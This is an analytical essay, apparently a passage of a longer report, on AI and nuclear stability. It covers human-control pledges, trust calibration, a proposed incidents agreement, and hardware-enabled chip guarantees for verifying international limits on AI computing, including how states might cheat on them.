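Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. An inspector in a command centre might see an officer at a console, but not whether the software waits for the officer's approval or acts after 60 seconds of silence. As with other military software, the operators could change the setting after an inspection, and a full examination would reveal too much to a rival. Some choices are easier to see, such as whether a nuclear bomber has a cockpit, but software that warns or advises leaves no such physical evidence.

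The best reason to believe the pledges is that leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons anyway. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber and liked having a "man in the loop". The pledges are easy to keep because they match what governments already prefer, but they change little unless those preferences shift.

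### Why insecure states may take more risks with AI

Those preferences might shift if a state comes to doubt its ability to retaliate, since Horowitz predicts that such states will take more risks with AI. Automation can offer speed and endurance but reduce reliability, a trade-off that makes little sense for a state whose weapons would survive an attack anyway.

Suppose two governments each see a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack in any year. The secure government thinks an attack would have a 1 per cent chance of preventing it from retaliating, while the insecure one puts that chance at 40 per cent. An automatic launch system would halve each government's chance of being unable to retaliate, but would add a 0.05 per cent chance each year of an accidental launch. If both governments consider an accidental launch as bad as a failure to retaliate, the secure one should reject the system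 because it would reduce the yearly risk of failing to retaliate by only 0.005 percentage points. The insecure one would reduce that risk by 0.2 points, four times the added risk of an accident.

Horowitz expects countries that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this theory less well, because its arsenal is large and varied. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war because it feels weak in conventional forces. The Soviet Union also had a huge arsenal when it built Perimeter, which was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. To be confident in its second strike, a country must therefore also be confident that someone will be able to order it.

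The type of government may matter too. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may prefer machines that cannot disobey, although they may also be reluctant to delegate power to an algorithm. Because only nine states have nuclear weapons, the effect of this distrust will be hard to separate from that of military weakness.

If Horowitz is right, human-control pledges are least reliable when they matter most. A government that feared AI had exposed its submarines or mobile launchers would have a new reason to automate its response, and outsiders would not see it break the pledge. He also expects insecure states to be less willing to sign such a pledge.

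### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz adds that the danger depends on how well people's trust in AI matches its performance. He expects a period of too much trust (hype) and then one of too little (a "trust gap"), and both have military precedents. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft, partly because their crews placed too much trust in a system that misidentified the planes. Years later, a survey found that soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. With experience, trust should eventually match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

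Both errors are dangerous in a nuclear crisis. An overconfident government might believe a false alarm, while during a trust gap officers might ignore an AI system that correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz notes that a little distrust can help guard against automation bias, and that some technologies, such as DVD players, were never hyped.

Horowitz's model gives no dates, so planners cannot use it to predict when warning systems will become safer. Two rivals may also be at different stages. Officers could be especially slow to learn how much to trust AI, because they need experience with a particular system and developers replace leading models within months. Horowitz recommends more training, because he and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it.

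### An agreement on accidents with autonomous weapons

Horowitz also recommends confidence-building measures, which aim to make accidental or unintended war less likely. They are usually less formal than arms control treaties and can include sharing information, allowing observers, setting rules for military encounters and limiting how ready forces are to fight.

Horowitz's most specific proposal is an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies notified each other of certain activities and shared information, which he thinks mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under the proposed agreement, governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other when one malfunctions.

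Suppose an American naval drone rams a Chinese frigate in peacetime, and Beijing initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. It thinks Washington would report a real accident 90 per cent of the time, and would falsely claim one 30 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. If Washington reports an accident, the chance that it was an attack falls to about 8 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

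In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might start with a suspicion of 60 per cent and think Washington would lie 80 per cent of the time. The same message would then reduce that suspicion only to 57 per cent. This supports Horowitz's view that the agreement would work best in peacetime. Washington could make the message more convincing by recalling nearby drones, which an attacker would be reluctant to do.

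Governments may also be reluctant to explain a malfunction, because the explanation could help a rival build more reliable weapons. Horowitz would prefer to share methods that improve safety without improving military performance. He compares them to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but admits that nobody yet knows how an equivalent for AI would work.

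The US–China incident channel could become the basis for such an agreement if the two governments decided which military accidents it covers and who would answer it at night.

### How an AI chip could prove what it has done

Limits on computing would restrict the development of AI itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a way to verify such limits. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor" that monitors how the chip is used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes pairing the processor with a secure enclosure to protect the chip from tampering.

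The system would work in five steps, which draw mainly on Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*:

1. States agree on a design. If they don't trust one another, rival blocs can each supply a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the two disagree.
2. Inspectors watch the factories, and independent laboratories test a random sample of finished chips.
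3. An international body keeps a register of chips and data centres, and inspects them for tampering and missing equipment.
4. When a company trains a model, the guarantee processor measures, for example, how much computing the company uses. It then produces a digitally signed statement that the total stayed below the agreed limit, without revealing the model or its data.
5. Other states check the signature. If a data centre stops producing statements, they can demand an explanation, impose sanctions or stop complying themselves.

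If inspectors thoroughly tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one if 1,000 chips were compromised, but only about 10 per cent if 100 were. Training a large model in secret would take many compromised chips, but copying a finished model out of a protected data centre might take only one, which the inspectors would almost certainly miss.

States could also have the chips enforce the rules, so that a chip would stop working if used for a forbidden training run. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the participating states. Enforcement would give rivals more warning if a state decided to leave the agreement. Under verification alone, a state with a million chips could stop reporting and immediately use all of them as it liked. If the chips enforced the rules, it would first have to build unrestricted ones,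 and replacing the million at 30,000 a month would take almost three years.

### A balance of power is not a secure deterrent

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two aims, one of which is a "balance of power guarantee" that would assure states that no rival will get far ahead in AI overall. To provide it, states could cap the computing used to train a model or the total computing in data centres. The cap on data centres would require keeping track of chips but no new hardware. States could also share access to the leading models, or give each bloc a veto over the others' most ambitious training runs.

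Equal AI capabilities would not necessarily protect two rivals' nuclear forces. If both learned to track submarines, each could threaten the other's fleet and would have more reason to strike first.

A "sovereignty guarantee" addresses that danger more directly. A state could keep advancing in AI but would promise not to use it to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. For a known technology, states might be able to verify the promise without special chips, as they did with missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Verification would be much harder for methods that nobody has foreseen, because inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might come closer to feasible if AI running on monitored chips eventually did most of the research, but they concede that it would still be intrusive and very difficult.

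In undersea detection, for example, a guarantee processor could measure how much computing a sonar model used, but it could not easily distinguish a model meant to find whales from one meant to find submarines. The same software might do both, and the difference would lie in how its owner used the results.

A weaker state that lets a rival pull ahead in return for a promise about known technologies will also have less economic and military leverage when a new threat appears. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press early for a balance of power guarantee, while leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee.

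### What is ready and how a state could cheat

The table shows how far the necessary parts had developed when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025.

| Task | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Tracking new chips and large data centres | Feasible without new hardware |
| Building secure processors and software | Open designs exist, but for other purposes |
| Protecting a chip from a government that has it in its own laboratory | Existing protections may be insufficient |
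| Measuring the computing used in training | Relatively feasible once the monitored chips exist |
| Testing what a model can do when its owner wants to hide it | Very difficult |
| Proving that nobody is developing a new threat to nuclear forces | Extremely challenging |

Undeclared chips are the simplest way to cheat. Suppose an agreement limits each training run to what 100,000 chips can do in three months. A secret data centre with 50,000 chips could reach that limit in six months and double it in a year. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most existing chips, because relatively few companies own them, but they admit it would be hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained buildings, or for leading researchers who suddenly change their habits. American export controls suggest the problem would persist. After the United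 States closed legal loopholes in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced them.

Better algorithms could defeat the limits without any hidden chips, because the same amount of computing would produce a more capable model each year. Aarne and Petrie reply that the states with the most computing would benefit from those algorithms too, so these states would stay ahead and could use their better models for defence. In their view, an agreement would therefore only need to govern the most advanced models at any given time.

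That is a good answer to the danger of terrorists or small states catching up, but a weaker one for nuclear planners. A model good enough to find submarines threatens them even if much better models exist elsewhere. The submarines' owner would be safe only if its own AI could find a countermeasure, which the physics of the sea might not allow.

The guarantee processors would also rely on digital signatures, and AI has already found a serious weakness in one proposed signature method, HAWK. A state that could forge signatures could fake compliance or send false updates to other countries' chips. Aarne and Petrie have a related worry, that one state could find a flaw that lets it unlock a very large number of chips. That state could then escape the rules while its rivals remained bound, and even the suspicion that it had done so might push them towards drastic action.

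### Why the leader might accept limits

One objection is that the country ahead in AI has little reason to give up its advantage. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington seems unlikely to design a chip jointly with a country to which it refuses to sell its best ones.

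A lead in AI can be dangerous to the leader if it frightens a rival into attacking. Suppose an unrestricted lead is worth 40 to the leader but carries a 5 per cent chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 500. The expected loss from an attack is 25. A balance of power guarantee that required the leader to give up all 40 would leave it worse off, even if it removed the danger completely. A sovereignty guarantee that required it to give up only 10 would be worth accepting, provided the rival believed it. But sovereignty guarantees are very hard to verify, so they are the kind the rival has least reason to trust.

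Aarne and Petrie also suggest ways for the leader to give up less under a balance of power. The leader could charge market prices for access to its models and run them on protected chips, so that customers could use the models but not copy them. A veto could give weaker states bargaining power even if they seldom used it. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from threats of sabotage.

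These answers are more persuasive if the leading country is unsure it will stay ahead. While Washington remains confident, the first use of the chips is more likely to be one-sided. For example, an American company could sell AI chips abroad that report their location, which would help enforce export controls. This would give engineers practical experience with the technology but would not reassure China about American AI.

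### How far ahead each assurance lets a state plan

An assurance is useful to planners if it removes an uncertainty for long enough to affect a decision and leaves them time to respond if it fails.

| Assurance | Uncertainty it reduces | How long it might last | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | Whether a rival would let a machine launch nuclear weapons | Until a government changes its mind | Other states may find out only in a crisis |
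| Incidents agreement | Whether an accident was deliberate | Mainly while relations are calm | States fall back on their own suspicions |
| Verified limit on computing | How far a rival's AI could advance | Several years, with regular revision | A sudden race, or a slower one if chips enforce the rules |
| Sovereignty guarantee | Whether a rival is developing ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent | Nobody can say | A state may lose its deterrent without warning |

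A human-control pledge should not change how many submarines or missiles a state buys, because it does not affect how many would survive an attack. It may still be useful for crisis planning, since it requires almost nothing of the states that make it and gives officials a reason to discuss how their warning systems work. But it can depend heavily on individual leaders, and Biden left office about two months after his agreement with Xi. Reuters reports that even Putin, who signed the Shenzhen peace declaration with Trump and Xi, said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

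A limit on computing could affect purchases, but less than its length suggests. In the earlier submarine example, AI made undersea research 2.7 times faster from 2030, and science reached the level expected for 2080 in about 2048. Suppose a verified limit held the speed-up to 1.4 times for ten years and then collapsed. Science would reach that level in about 2053, only about five years later. The US Navy would have more time to develop countermeasures, but it would still need a plan for Columbia-class boats due to serve for three decades after that.
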